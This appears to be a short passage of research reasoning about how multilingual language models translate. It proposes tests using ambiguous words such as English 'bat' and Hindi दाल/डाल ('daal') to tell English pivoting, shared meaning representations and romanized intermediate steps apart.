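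A shared representation of meaning can't produce the romanized fragment "aza", because no part of the meaning of "door" corresponds to it. The shared space would also have to contain the word's sound or spelling. An English anchor can't explain the fragment either, since "aza" isn't part of the English word. Both accounts therefore need a separate explanation for romanized pieces, and evidence for either one does little to show whether romanization is a step in the computation.

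Ambiguous English words could help show whether a model translates through English or through a representation of meaning shared across languages. English uses "bat" for both the animal and the club, while French and Chinese have separate words for the two. If a model translating the French word for the animal passed through the English word, the Chinese word for the club should gain some probability during the translation. It should gain much less if the model represented only the meaning.

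The same method could test for a romanized step. In Hindi, दाल (lentils) and डाल (branch) start with different consonants, but people usually write both as "daal" in Latin letters. A model that relied on this spelling should sometimes confuse the two words when writing Devanagari. Such confusion would be less likely if the model used a precise code for sound, because the consonants sound different in Hindi.
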